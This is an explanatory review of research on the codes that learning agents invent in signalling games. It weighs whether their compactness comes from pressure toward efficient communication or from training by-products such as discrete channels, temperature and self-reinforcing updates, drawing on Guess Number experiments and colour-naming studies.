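# Whether the languages that learning agents invent are efficient codes or by-products of training

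## How agents come to share a code, and what it means to call it efficient

An emergent language is a system of signals that artificial agents, usually neural networks, work out between themselves while learning a task. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 publications on such languages in *A Survey on Emergent Language*. Researchers give two or more agents a job that needs cooperation, open a channel between them and reward the group for success. After enough rounds the agents do the job well, and their messages tend to look unlike anything a person would write. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe a language in which the message for pizza was 5261 2250 5211. In that message, 5261 corresponded to food, 2250 to baked food and 5211 to pizzas.

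An outsider can find order in that code, but not in many others, and researchers have offered two broad explanations for those. Agents may compress their messages, as people once did in telegrams, because a compact code does better in training. Or the codes may be by-products of the training procedure, and their brevity or strangeness may not help the agents at all. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing something about how the agents learn and defining "efficient" more strictly than people do in ordinary speech.

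### The signalling game

Most of the controlled evidence comes from one small game. The philosopher David Lewis described it in his 1969 book *Convention* to show how a signal could acquire a meaning without anyone agreeing on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains his analysis, in which a convention is a solution to a recurring coordination problem. The solution is arbitrary because another would also have worked, but everyone has reason to keep to it as long as the others do. Driving on the right is the standard example.

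The game has two players, a sender and a receiver, and a round runs like this:

1. Chance picks an input, and only the sender sees it.
2. The sender chooses a message from a fixed stock of symbols.
3. The receiver reads the message, without knowing the input, and acts.
4. If the act is the right one for that input, both players score 1. Otherwise both score 0.

Lewis assumed that the players were rational and understood their situation. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later dropped that assumption. In his version, as *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes it, natural selection or simple learning adjusts the sender's rule for choosing signals and the receiver's rule for acting on them. Neural networks fit this version well because they begin with random settings and change only in response to results.

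Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built the game for networks that take photographs as input. Each round used two pictures, drawn from 463 kinds of object such as cats, apples and cars. The sender received both pictures, with the target marked, and sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver got the symbol and the same pictures in random order, then chose one. The two networks learned only from their shared score, and the researchers never specified which symbols were correct. After 50,000 games, the receivers chose the target in 99 to 100 per cent of test rounds.

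Agents often come to share a code, but this is not guaranteed. If the sender emits the same symbol every time and the receiver ignores it, neither can do better by changing alone, and the pair may stay stuck.

### Training through a discrete message

A neural network usually learns by gradient descent. The training program measures the error at the output, works backwards through the network to find how a tiny change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The backward pass, called backpropagation, requires the output of every step to change smoothly with its input.

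The sender's choice of symbol does not change smoothly with the scores it gives the symbols. Suppose it gives symbol 7 a score of 2.3 and symbol 4 a score of 2.1, and sends whichever scores higher. If the score of symbol 4 rises slightly, the sender still sends 7, so the error does not change and the gradient is zero. When that score passes 2.3, the message switches abruptly to 4, and no gradient exists at that point. Drawing the symbol at random from the sender's probabilities does not solve the problem, because the draw is just as abrupt. The receiver does not have this problem, because everything after the message is smooth.

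Engineers can avoid the problem by letting agents exchange real numbers, so that the error passes straight back from the receiver to the sender. One method in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) does this during training. But Lazaridou and Baroni point out that such a pair amounts to one large network, in which each half has access to the other's inner workings. A discrete channel keeps the agents separate but blocks the error signal between them. Researchers mostly use one of two workarounds.

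REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, treats the message as a gamble. The sender draws a message from its current probabilities, the receiver acts, and the training program compares the reward with a running average of past rewards. If the result beat the average, the program makes that message more likely for that input. If it fell short, the program makes it less likely. In symbols, the update follows the average of

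(R − b) ∇ log P(m)

where R is the reward, b the running average, P(m) the probability that the sender gave to message m, and ∇ the gradient with respect to the sender's weights. The method needs nothing from the receiver except a score. Over many draws it points the right way, but any single draw is a poor guide, and the number of possible messages can be enormous. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, used a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols and messages of up to 14, which allows some 10⁵⁶ different strings at full length.

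The other workaround, the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, replaces the hard choice with a soft one while training lasts. In the formula that Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, proposed, the sender transmits a blend of all the symbols, in which symbol i has the share

yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here pᵢ is the sender's probability for the symbol, gᵢ is random noise that stands in for the draw, and τ is the temperature. Suppose three symbols have noisy scores (the terms in the inner brackets) of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the blend is 67 per cent the first symbol, 24 per cent the second and 9 per cent the third. At a temperature of 10, it is nearly even, at 37, 33 and 30 per cent. At 0.1, the first symbol takes more than 99.99 per cent, so the message is almost discrete. Because the shares change smoothly, backpropagation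 can pass through them. Jang and colleagues explain that lowering the temperature makes the messages more like the discrete ones the agents will finally use, but also makes the gradients more erratic.

A blend can also carry more information than a symbol. Havrylov and Titov saw success fall by up to 20 per cent when agents trained on blends switched to real symbols. To avoid this, they sent the receiver a real symbol and used the blend only to compute gradients in the backward pass. REINFORCE usually took five times as many updates as this method, although REINFORCE did better when messages were one symbol long. Researchers still use the plain game with a Gumbel-Softmax layer, for instance in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025).

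Both workarounds add something to training that is not part of the task and could affect which code the agents end up with. One uses a temperature, and users of the other, REINFORCE, commonly add a small bonus for unpredictable choices so that the sender keeps trying new symbols. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, found that their agents needed a little of this bonus to learn, but that too much prevented communication altogether.

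### Short messages, little information, little effort

The most familiar kind of efficiency in human language concerns length. George Kingsley Zipf observed that frequently used words tend to be shorter than rare ones. This pattern is now called the law of abbreviation, and Lazaridou and Baroni describe it as universal in natural languages. Zipf explained it by least effort, as Galke and Raviv (2024) note in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*. Speakers save the most effort when the words they use most are easy to produce. Neural networks don't have to make this effort, and agents tend to write long messages when training doesn't penalize length.

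A code may also be efficient in how much information it sends, which is a separate quantity with its own unit. Suppose the sender can see four inputs, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. News that A occurred settles as much as one toss of a coin, and counts as 1 bit. News of B counts as 2 bits, and news of C or D as 3. The average, weighted by how often each input comes up, is the entropy:

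H = Σ p log₂(1/p) = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits

Of four codes that a sender could use to write in 0s and 1s, two distinguish every input and the other two indicate only whether A occurred.

| Input | Fixed length | Variable length | A or not | A or not, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1/2) | 00 | 0 | 0 | 0000 |
| B (1/4) | 01 | 10 | 1 | 1111 |
| C (1/8) | 10 | 110 | 1 | 1111 |
| D (1/8) | 11 | 111 | 1 | 1111 |
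| Average length in symbols | 2 | 1.75 | 1 | 4 |
| Information in bits | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1 | 1 |

The variable-length code gives the most common input the shortest message, broadly in line with Zipf's law. It also reaches a limit proved by Claude Shannon. When messages follow one another without gaps, no code that identifies every input can average fewer binary symbols per message than the entropy of the inputs. If the game marks the end of each message without using a symbol, agents can go below this limit, because the length of a message then also carries information. The messages 0, 1, 00 and 01, for example, average 1.25 symbols. The fixed-length code averages a quarter of a symbol more than the variable-length code and carries the same amount of information.

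Whether 1.75 bits is efficient depends on the task. A receiver that must identify the input needs at least 1.75 bits. If it only needs to know whether A occurred, 1 bit is enough, so both codes that name every input send 0.75 bits too many, even though one of them is already as short as Shannon's limit allows. The padded code sends no surplus information, but it uses four symbols where one would be enough.

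Something like padding occurs in practice. *EGG* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a software toolkit for these games, reports a game in which a sender described a handwritten digit in two symbols and a receiver tried to redraw it. The first symbol tended to determine which digit the receiver drew. When the first symbol was 7, the second set the angle of a handwritten 1, but when the first was 4 or 8, the receiver ignored the second.

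Message entropy, the average information in a message, therefore has a ceiling and a floor. If the sender always gives the same input the same message, message entropy equals the information the message carries about the input, so it cannot exceed the entropy of the inputs. For the pair to succeed, it also cannot fall below the amount of information the receiver needs but lacks. In their paper on message entropy, Kharitonov and colleagues derive both limits from standard inequalities and add that the floor drops when the receiver can already see part of the input. In the example with A, the floor is 1 bit and the ceiling is 1.75, and any code that gives A its own message earns full reward, whatever its entropy within that range. A code can also carry enough information and still fail. If A and B share one message while C and D each have their own, the code carries about 1.06 bits, but the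 receiver cannot tell A from B.

Time and effort must be measured separately. A receiver may act on the first symbol of a long message and ignore the rest, and an exchange of several short messages may take longer than a single long one. Time and effort matter in training only if they affect the reward. A channel cost is any loss of reward that grows with the length, number or duration of messages, and in the basic game it is zero.

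### An efficient outcome and a reward for efficiency

Measurements like these can establish whether a code is efficient. How it became efficient is a separate question, though people often confuse the two.

In the four-input example, suppose the sender can use any of the 14 strings of one to three 0s and 1s. Every code that gives each input its own string lets the receiver name the input, so all 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 = 24,024 such codes earn the same reward. Only 24 have the lowest possible average length. If agents reached one of those 24 in run after run, the cause would be something other than luck, most obviously a penalty on length. But the cause might also be how the networks start out or how the training program changes them. The code would then be efficient as a by-product, with no reward for efficiency.

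In the photograph game, Lazaridou and colleagues tried two designs of sender. Given 100 symbols, a generic network used only 2 and succeeded in 99 per cent of test games. A network built to compare the two pictures feature by feature used 58 and succeeded in all of them. A sender needs at least two symbols to convey any information, so the generic network used as few as it could. Yet both networks trained on the same images for the same reward, and neither was rewarded for using fewer symbols, so the difference came from their design. Lazaridou and Baroni later wrote of this game that the agents' language had evolved to minimise effort. That describes the two-symbol code, but these figures alone don't support it as an explanation, because the 58-symbol code developed under the same reward.

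Galke and Raviv usefully distinguish pressures that come with the training objective from pressures that a designer has to add. The objective of every signalling game rewards agents for being understood, but it penalises long messages only if a designer adds that penalty. The rival explanations of agent codes differ over how much the objective and the training process can produce without added pressures, so they predict different results when an experimenter changes the penalty on messages or the training method.

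According to the efficiency-pressure explanation, learning itself favours codes that send little more than the task requires, even when messages carry no penalty. Two learners have to find a code and then keep using it in the same way, and a simpler code may be easier to maintain. According to the channel-cost explanation, agents have a reason to send less only where designers penalise the length of messages, their number or the time they take.

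Drift is change in a code that the reward neither favours nor prevents. If both partners swap the symbols for A and B, they succeed as often as before, and a long series of such harmless changes can make a code very different from the original. A by-product, which some authors call a spandrel, is a feature that training produces although it does not help the task. It might come from the design of the network, as the two-symbol vocabulary did, or from a wording that happened to be in the message when the agents were rewarded.

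## Why a discrete channel makes agents send little more than the task needs

The efficiency-pressure explanation predicts that agents will drop surplus information even when they aren't penalized for sending it. To test this, an experimenter has to know exactly how much information the receiver lacks and be able to change that amount without changing what the sender sees. Kharitonov and colleagues designed two games that meet these requirements for their paper on message entropy, released in 2019 and published in 2020. The agents usually sent little more than the receiver needed, and the researchers traced this to the discrete channel.

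### How much the receiver needs

In the Guess Number game, a program picks a whole number from 0 to 255 uniformly at random and writes it as eight binary digits. The sender sees all eight. The receiver sees only the last k of them, gets one symbol from the sender and has to produce the whole number. The value of k stays fixed throughout a training run, but the sender never sees it and can adapt to it only through the results of the game. The vocabulary usually has 1,024 symbols, four times as many as there are numbers, so the sender can give every number its own symbol.

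In a successful pair, the entropy of the messages has to lie between 8 − k and 8 bits. Call the sender's number X, the digits that the receiver sees K, the message M and the receiver's answer Y. H(M | K) stands for the average information in the message for someone who already knows K. Then

8 = H(X) ≥ H(M) ≥ H(M | K) ≥ H(Y | K) ≈ 8 − k

The first inequality is the usual upper bound for a sender that always gives the same input the same message. The next holds because knowing K can lower the message's entropy on average but cannot raise it. Once K is fixed, the receiver's answer depends only on the message, so the answer's entropy cannot exceed the message's. A successful receiver almost always gives the right number. Someone who knows k of that number's digits still lacks 8 − k, and each missing digit carries one bit because it is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

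Suppose k is 5 and the number is 178, which is 10110010 in binary. The receiver sees the last five digits, 10010, and lacks the first three, 101. Three binary digits have eight possible settings, so eight symbols are enough. Each symbol covers 32 numbers, and the receiver uses the digits it sees to tell them apart. This code has an entropy of 3 bits. A sender that gives each of the 256 numbers its own symbol transmits 8 bits, five of which repeat what the receiver can already see. The entropy of the message, H(M), is then 8 bits, but its entropy given the receiver's digits, H(M | K), is still 3. Both codes let the receiver answer correctly every time, so they earn the same reward.

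If training picked among successful codes at random, almost no run would end near the minimum, because wasteful codes far outnumber efficient ones. With 1,024 symbols, there are about 10⁷⁵⁵ ways to give every number its own symbol, but only about 10¹⁶⁷ ways to succeed with 3 bits.

### What the agents sent

Kharitonov and colleagues trained their agents with Gumbel-Softmax, with REINFORCE and with a hybrid called the Stochastic Computation Graph method. In the hybrid, the sender learns by trial and error, as in REINFORCE, while the receiver learns by ordinary backpropagation. In all three methods, the agents' loss depended on the receiver's answers and included no penalty for sending information. REINFORCE and the hybrid even included the bonus for unpredictable choices, which pushes message entropy up.

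Under every method, message entropy stayed near 8 − k bits as long as the receiver lacked at least one digit, and it rose each time the researchers hid another digit. The rise alone proves little, because they analysed only runs in which the agents got more than 99 per cent of the numbers right, and such agents have to send about 8 − k bits. This requirement does not explain why entropy stayed close to that minimum when it could have reached 8 bits in every version of the game.

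Keeping only successful runs might contribute to this result. More than half of the runs succeeded with Gumbel-Softmax and the hybrid, but only about 20 per cent did with REINFORCE. If agents with wasteful codes fail more often, discarding the failures leaves mostly compact codes, even if no pair of agents ever simplified its code.

The researchers' records of training suggest that pairs did simplify their codes. For each k below 8, they plotted one randomly chosen successful run and one failed run for both Gumbel-Softmax and the hybrid. Message entropy generally fell towards the minimum when it started above it. It rose when it started below, and in successful runs it stopped at the minimum or slightly above. Failed runs had entropies both above and below those of successful runs, so wasteful codes do not obviously explain the failures. With only one success and one failure per setting,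 these plots cannot rule out some effect of selection.

The researchers also tried temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 in Gumbel-Softmax training and found that lower ones, which make messages more nearly discrete, consistently brought message entropy closer to the minimum. They tested all the agents with single symbols, so the difference must have arisen during training. They concluded that a more discrete channel creates a stronger pressure to send less.

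The pattern changed little as the vocabulary varied from 256 to 4,096 symbols. It also held when agents could send strings of symbols, although entropy lay further above the minimum as the number of possible strings grew. Each string counts as one message in these measurements, so the results are compatible with the long messages that Galke and Raviv report when length is not penalized.

In the second game, the sender saw a picture of two handwritten digits that together made a number from 00 to 99. The researchers sorted these numbers into 2, 4, 10, 20, 25, 50 or 100 equal groups by their remainder when divided by the number of groups. The receiver, which saw no picture, had to name the group. With two groups, the receiver needed to know only whether the number was odd or even, which takes 1 bit. With 100 groups, it needed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The vocabulary of 1,024 symbols allowed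 the sender to transmit up to 10 bits.

Only Gumbel-Softmax trained these larger networks reliably, with a success rate of about 80 per cent, and the researchers again kept only the successful runs. Message entropy tended to stay close to the minimum, and lower temperatures again brought it closer. So in the game with two groups, the sender mostly worked out the answer and sent it, although it could have described the picture and let the receiver work out the answer. The receiver's simplicity does not seem to explain this, because giving the receiver two extra layers raised message entropy only slightly on average with 2, 10 and 20 groups and otherwise changed it little.

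Kharitonov and colleagues use these results to explain a 2018 finding. Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni had trained agents to tell apart photographs of about 500 kinds of thing, and the agents' symbols described low-level features of the images instead of the kinds. Naming one of 500 kinds takes about 9 bits, whereas comparing a feature such as average brightness takes only a few and may be enough to pick the right photograph. In related work, *A Combinatorial Approach to Neural Emergent Communication* (2024) attributes messages in which few symbols help identify the target to the way designers sample training data. It reports that agents learn to use more symbols when the data require more to identify the target.

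### When the receiver needs nothing

At k = 8 the receiver sees the whole number, so the sender needs to transmit no information. The senders in this version still transmitted a considerable amount, whereas a sender under pressure to send as little as possible should send the same symbol every time.

Kharitonov and colleagues tested whether the receivers used the messages by shuffling them. They collected the sender's messages for every possible number and shuffled them, so that each symbol was as common as before but unrelated to the number. They then gave the receiver the shuffled messages along with its own, unshuffled digits. When k is 5, the receiver can at best guess the three missing digits, and it will be right one time in eight. Receivers that lacked digits fell to about the level that guessing allows. At k = 8, where receivers already had every digit, accuracy barely changed, so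 they must have been ignoring the messages.

The researchers therefore treat k = 8 as a case without communication, in which nothing pushes the sender to simplify. This is reasonable, and it rules out the explanation that senders in these experiments tended towards few symbols whatever the receiver did. The case also shows that message entropy can be a misleading measure of communication, because by that measure alone these senders would appear to be communicating.

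A message can also be useless when the receiver gets the same information another way. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) simulated two humanoid robots carrying a box by fixed handles to a destination only one of them could see. Pairs without a communication channel succeeded in 99.9 per cent of trials, and pairs with one did no better. The robot that could not see the destination could apparently feel through the handles where its partner was going.

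### Coordination or self-reinforcement

Kharitonov and colleagues attribute the low entropy to the difficulty of coordinating two learners. A sender gains nothing from a new symbol until the receiver learns how to respond to it, and each additional symbol gives the pair more to learn and retain. Discovering new messages tends to raise entropy, but the difficulty of coordination keeps it low. As evidence, they cite periods of training in which entropy fell while accuracy held steady or improved, although the run they give as an example eventually failed.

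Their account is plausible because a compact code gives both agents more practice with each symbol. With k at 5, a receiver that has to learn 256 symbols sees each one about once in 256 rounds. If the sender uses only eight, the receiver sees each one 32 times as often. The agents could therefore settle on the compact code during training, even though both codes earn the same reward once learned.

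The researchers also tried to show that discreteness makes coordination hard. In the digit game with ten groups, they replaced all the training labels with random ones, so that the agents could do well only by memorising them. Two comparison systems without a discrete channel learned the labels almost perfectly within 150 passes through the data. After 200 passes, agents with a Gumbel-Softmax channel at a temperature of 10 had reached 80 per cent accuracy, while those at a temperature of 1 were still well below 20 per cent. Guessing would give 10 per cent. An extra layer of neurons helped the agents at a temperature of 1 memorise mainly when it was in the sender, before the channel. Its position mattered much less at the higher temperature.

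On their interpretation, agents that share the work of memorising must exchange a lot of information, which a nearly discrete channel makes difficult. But the sender could memorise all the labels itself and transmit only the answer, which takes about 3.3 bits whether the labels are real or random. The experiment therefore shows that a noisy, nearly discrete channel hinders joint learning, but not that agents with a working code will drop information they don't need.

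The same channel also made agents more resistant to images that the researchers had altered to mislead them, with the best results at a temperature of 0.1. This advantage cannot explain why the agents adopted compact codes, because the researchers tested them on altered images only after training.

Training can also shrink a vocabulary when there is nothing to coordinate. In *Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2022) proposed FiLex, a model in which using a word makes it more likely to come up again. FiLex begins with S words of equal weight. At each step it draws β words at random, in proportion to their weights, and divides an extra weight α among the words drawn. More draws per update preserve variety. For example, suppose there are 64 words with a total starting weight of 1, and α is also 1. If the model draws one word before the first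 update, that word's share rises from 1/64 to about 51 per cent. If it draws eight different words, each rises to only about 7 per cent.

This model has no receiver, task or meanings, but it still makes predictions about real agents, because training also adjusts a sender based on the symbols it happened to use. Entropy should fall with more training steps and a higher learning rate. It should rise with a larger vocabulary, more rounds collected before each update, or a higher Gumbel-Softmax temperature. The last two make the updates smoother.

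Boldt and Mortensen tested these five predictions in four environments. The correlation had the predicted sign in all 20 cases, though it was weak in five. One environment was a signalling game. Another, called NoDyn, gave full reward whatever the agents did, so they had no reason to communicate. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation between training time and entropy was −0.49 in the signalling game and −0.81 in NoDyn. The correlation between temperature and entropy was 0.49 in the signalling game and 0.58 in NoDyn.

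The NoDyn result considerably weakens the argument from temperature. If a lower temperature reduces entropy even when the agents have nothing to communicate, the same effect in Guess Number is not good evidence that agents are economising on information. Part of the fall in entropy during training could have the same cause. The low entropy would then be a by-product of repeated updates, and it would end near the minimum the task needs because a pair of agents that fell below it would start to lose reward.

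Self-reinforcement does not explain everything either. FiLex predicts only the direction of each effect. In one of the four environments, where the receiver had to reconstruct a number, entropy fell at first but rose again with further training. The model also does not explain why a sender that begins with too few symbols would acquire more, whereas the task reward does. If self-reinforcement worked everywhere, it should also have reduced the surplus information at k = 8.

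The two games may differ there because they pass the error signal back to the agents differently. A Guess Number receiver that ignores its messages sends no useful signal back to the sender, so training changes the sender little. In NoDyn, the training program reinforces whatever the agents do. Training at k = 8 may also have been short, because the receiver only had to copy its own digits and Kharitonov and colleagues stopped each run once accuracy passed 99 per cent.

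Coordination and self-reinforcement probably both contribute to the low entropy in Guess Number. Each can lower entropy towards the minimum needed to succeed at the task. Coordination favours a compact code because such a code helps two learners understand each other, so it fits the efficiency-pressure explanation, but self-reinforcement does not. The published experiments do not show how much each contributes.

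### Tests with other agents

*Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, also by Boldt and Mortensen, is the closest recent check on the original finding. They trained agents in 411 signalling games with randomly chosen settings, including temperatures from 0.1 to 10 and vocabularies from 2 to 30,000 symbols. Agents that succeeded more often tended to use codes with higher entropy (a correlation of 0.57), as one would expect if success requires information. But the results varied enough that the researchers declined to call the pattern strict entropy minimisation.

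Their abstract says the results corroborate earlier findings of entropy minimisation, but this refers to a different comparison. They measured how well training on the agents' messages prepared a language model to learn human languages, and found that the messages had little more entropy than this benefit seemed to require. The agents were not rewarded for producing messages that helped the language model. The study also measured the entropy of single symbols instead of whole messages, and included unsuccessful runs. It is weak evidence against the original result, but it suggests that entropy may not stay as close to the minimum the task needs in every combination of settings as it did in Guess Number.

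Another of Chauhan and Bera's simulations bears more directly on the coordination account. Two robot arms had to lift a bar and carry it to one of four targets. One arm, the sender, saw the target, while the other saw neither the target nor the bar's position. The sender had four symbols, or 2 bits, for each decision. A sender programmed with a ready-made code for the target achieved an average success rate of 94 per cent. Senders that had to learn their own code reached 56 per cent, which was not significantly better than the 49 per cent that pairs reached without a channel.

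The researchers then paired new senders with receivers that had already learned to follow the ready-made code, and success rose to 86 per cent. Apparently, these agents could keep using a useful code once they had one, but had more trouble finding it. Kharitonov and colleagues had put more weight on the difficulty of keeping a code in use. Both findings can be true, since four symbols for four targets leave no surplus for the agents to lose. The new senders also benefited from receivers that could already move well, and from twice as much training in total.

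Chauhan and Bera also prove that under a tight limit on information, the best message depends on what would change the receiver's action, not on everything the sender sees. In a small worked example, a code designed to reproduce the sender's observation lost 47 per cent of the value that communication could have added. Leaving out irrelevant details earns more reward in this setting because they take up room that useful ones need. In Guess Number, the 1,024 symbols are enough to give every number its own, so this argument cannot explain the low entropy there.

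*From Signals to Structure* (2026) tested a very different kind of agent, the language model. In a communication game, these agents usually settled on a separate meaning for each whole message, with no reusable parts. Across runs, the information that messages carried about the target correlated strongly, at 0.87, with the information they carried about the receiver's choice, and was only slightly greater. The receivers thus seem to have used most of what the senders told them about the target. The researchers also report that coordination fails as the number of possible codes grows, because a memory of fixed size then holds less evidence about each one. This supports the idea that large codes are hard for two agents to share, but it doesn't show whether agents that succeed later drop information they don't need.

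## Colour naming and the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy

Guess Number has a known minimum because every answer is either right or wrong. Most words can be more or less accurate. Someone who hears "blue" imagines a shade near the one the speaker saw, and a language with more colour words would bring the two closer. Without a fixed minimum, a vocabulary is efficient if it is as accurate as possible for the amount of information it transmits. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on colour names.

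Researchers chose colour largely because the human data are rich. In the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named the same 330 colour chips. Each chip also has coordinates in CIELAB, a three-dimensional map on which the distance between two nearby colours roughly matches how different they look. Researchers can therefore give neural networks the same chips and compare the networks' names for them with human ones.

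### The information bottleneck

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, scored naming systems with the information bottleneck, a formula that Naftali Tishby and two co-authors had published in 1999. In their model, the sender sees a chip but is slightly unsure of its exact shade. The sender's meaning, M, is a spread of probability over the possible colours, U, centred on that chip. The sender picks a word, W, from which the receiver infers the likely colours. The best naming system minimises

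F = I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

The first term is complexity, the information that words carry about the sender's meanings. In full,

I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂[q(w|m)/q(w)]

where p(m) is how often a meaning comes up, q(w|m) is the probability that the sender uses word w for it, and q(w) is how common the word is overall. For a sender that never varies its names, this is simply message entropy. The second term, I(W;U), is accuracy, the information that words carry about the colour itself. Higher accuracy means a smaller average gap between what the sender believes and what the receiver infers. The number β sets how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth.

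In a hypothetical example, four equally common shades are arranged in a row. When the sender sees shade 1, it assigns a probability of 75 per cent to shade 1 and 25 per cent to shade 2. It confuses 2 with 1, 3 with 4 and 4 with 3 to the same degree.

| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for all four | 0 | 0 |
| One word for 1 and 2, another for 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
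| One word for 1 and 3, another for 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.19 |
| A word for each shade | 2 | 1.19 |

Grouping neighbours is much better than grouping shades that look different, although each system uses its two words equally often. Giving each shade its own word doubles the complexity but adds only 0.19 bits of accuracy, because the sender can hardly tell neighbours apart. Of these four systems, the one that groups neighbours has the lowest F when β is between 1 and about 5.3. When β is below 1, a single word is best, because words can never carry more information about the colour than about the sender's meaning.

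Solving the formula for every β gives a curve that marks the highest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. A near-optimal system lies just below this curve. Zaslavsky and colleagues find the β that best fits a system, take the difference between the system's F and the lowest possible F, and divide it by β. They call the result the efficiency loss. A system with a low loss is not necessarily useful, because a language that uses the same word for all colours lies exactly on the curve.

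### Human languages

For the survey languages and English, Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated how often speakers gave each name to each chip. They used the naming data to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour, and tested the result on languages they had left out of the estimate. The average efficiency loss was 0.18 bits, and it rose to only 0.24 bits when they assumed that people mention all colours equally often.

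The best-fitting β averaged 1.03 across languages, so accuracy seems to carry only slightly more weight than simplicity. The formula also predicts that categories have soft boundaries, with speakers disagreeing about the colours near them, as they do in the survey.

The fit is worst for languages with few colour words. The formula predicts that yellow will be the first category to appear, but the main categories in these languages are black, white and red. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that these languages may have reached solutions that are efficient but not the best possible.

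With neural networks, researchers can change the conditions and see which ones make a vocabulary efficient.

### Networks with no complexity term

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained a sender and a receiver on a colour game. The sender saw a target chip and sent one of 1,024 symbols, and the receiver had to choose between the target and one other chip. The researchers varied the minimum distance between the two colours, so some pairs of agents had to make finer distinctions than others. The agents were trained only to succeed at the game, with no term in the loss for complexity.

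The analysis covered 60 runs in which the agents succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time. All 60 codes lay near the curve, and their inefficiency fell within the range found in human languages. Their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, almost the same range as the survey languages. A separate name for every chip would take about 8.4 bits.

The agents could have done better with more complex codes. For comparison, the researchers grouped the chips with a standard clustering algorithm and gave each cluster a name. In the hardest version of the game, the simplest of these codes that succeeded every time had a complexity of 5.39 bits, while the best agents used 2.50 bits and succeeded 95.45 per cent of the time. In the easiest version, the simplest perfect cluster code had 3.12 bits, while the best agents used 2.24 bits and succeeded 98.78 per cent of the time. Simpler perfect codes might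 exist, so the comparison may overstate how much complexity the agents would have needed to succeed every time.

In Guess Number, the agents sent about as much information as the task needed. In colour naming, they sent less than perfect performance required. Different success thresholds may explain part of the difference, since the researchers accepted runs at 95 per cent here but required 99 per cent in Guess Number. Still, the agents missed some reward, which suggests that they had trouble learning finer distinctions. Small networks do not seem to be the reason, because larger senders developed even simpler codes when the channel was discrete.

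A preference for simplicity doesn't explain everything either. When the researchers changed the game so that two words were enough, the agents always used at least three, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Making the channel continuous

To test whether the discrete channel was responsible, Chaabouni and colleagues kept the game fixed and changed how the agents trained. They compared REINFORCE, which uses discrete symbols throughout, with Gumbel-Softmax at temperatures of 1, 5 and 10, where higher temperatures make the channel more continuous.

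REINFORCE produced the simplest codes, despite its bonus for unpredictable choices. The codes became more complex as the temperature rose, and at a temperature of 10 they were also clearly less efficient. The researchers concluded that a discrete channel acts as a bottleneck and that human colour words may be efficient for the same reason.

The increase in complexity is weaker evidence than it looks. In Boldt and Mortensen's experiments, higher temperatures raised entropy even when agents had nothing to communicate. The loss of efficiency is more informative, because it means the agents were less accurate than they could have been at that level of complexity. But part of this loss may come from how the researchers measured it. They tested success with the sender's most probable word, but calculated efficiency from 25 randomly drawn words for each colour. A sender trained on blends could therefore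 succeed with its most probable word and still name colours erratically when its words were drawn at random.

A different game also produced efficient codes. In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (2020), Kågebäck and colleagues had the receiver identify a colour from the sender's word alone and rewarded it according to how close its choice was to the target. Chaabouni and colleagues note that these agents also struck a balance between accuracy and complexity close to that of human languages.

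### Networks trained to keep complexity low

Designers can also put the trade-off into training directly. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, trained agents to maximise

λ_U U(X,Y) − λ_I E[d(X,X̂)] − λ_C I(X;C)

X is what the sender observes, C is its message and Y is the receiver's action. U is utility, the task score. The second term penalises the average difference, d, between the sender's observation and the receiver's reconstruction of it, X̂, so it rewards informative messages. The last term penalises complexity. The three λs weight the terms separately. The agents train on an upper bound on complexity because the exact value is too hard to calculate.

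*Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which utility and informativeness conflict. A passenger with only two words is helping an inattentive driver keep a car straight. The best words for this task are "straight" and "veering". But if the driver needs to know the angle of the steering wheel, it is better to divide the angles into two equal halves, such as left and right. This second code is worse for driving straight but may be useful in other tasks.

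In the 2025 version of their colour game, the researchers first trained the agents with the weights on utility and informativeness set to 1, then raised the weight on complexity in small steps. The codes became simpler but stayed near the curve, and together they covered the human range. Their average efficiency loss was 0.024 bits.

Agents trained only for success in the game were already close to optimal, with losses of 0.06 or 0.08 depending on their design. The added terms made a larger difference to how closely the codes resembled human languages. The measure of this is a dissimilarity score, which is 0 when two naming systems are identical and consistent and 1 when the names in one give no information about the names in the other. Compared with human languages, agents trained with all three terms scored 0.151, while those trained only for success scored 0.42 or 0.38. Because the comparison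 adds two terms at once, it does not isolate the effect of the complexity penalty.

Tucker and colleagues (2022) report that they needed to raise the complexity penalty to match the variety of human languages, while Chaabouni and colleagues' agents produced simple codes without a penalty. These results are compatible because Tucker and colleagues also rewarded informativeness, and they needed the penalty to counter the finer distinctions this reward encourages.

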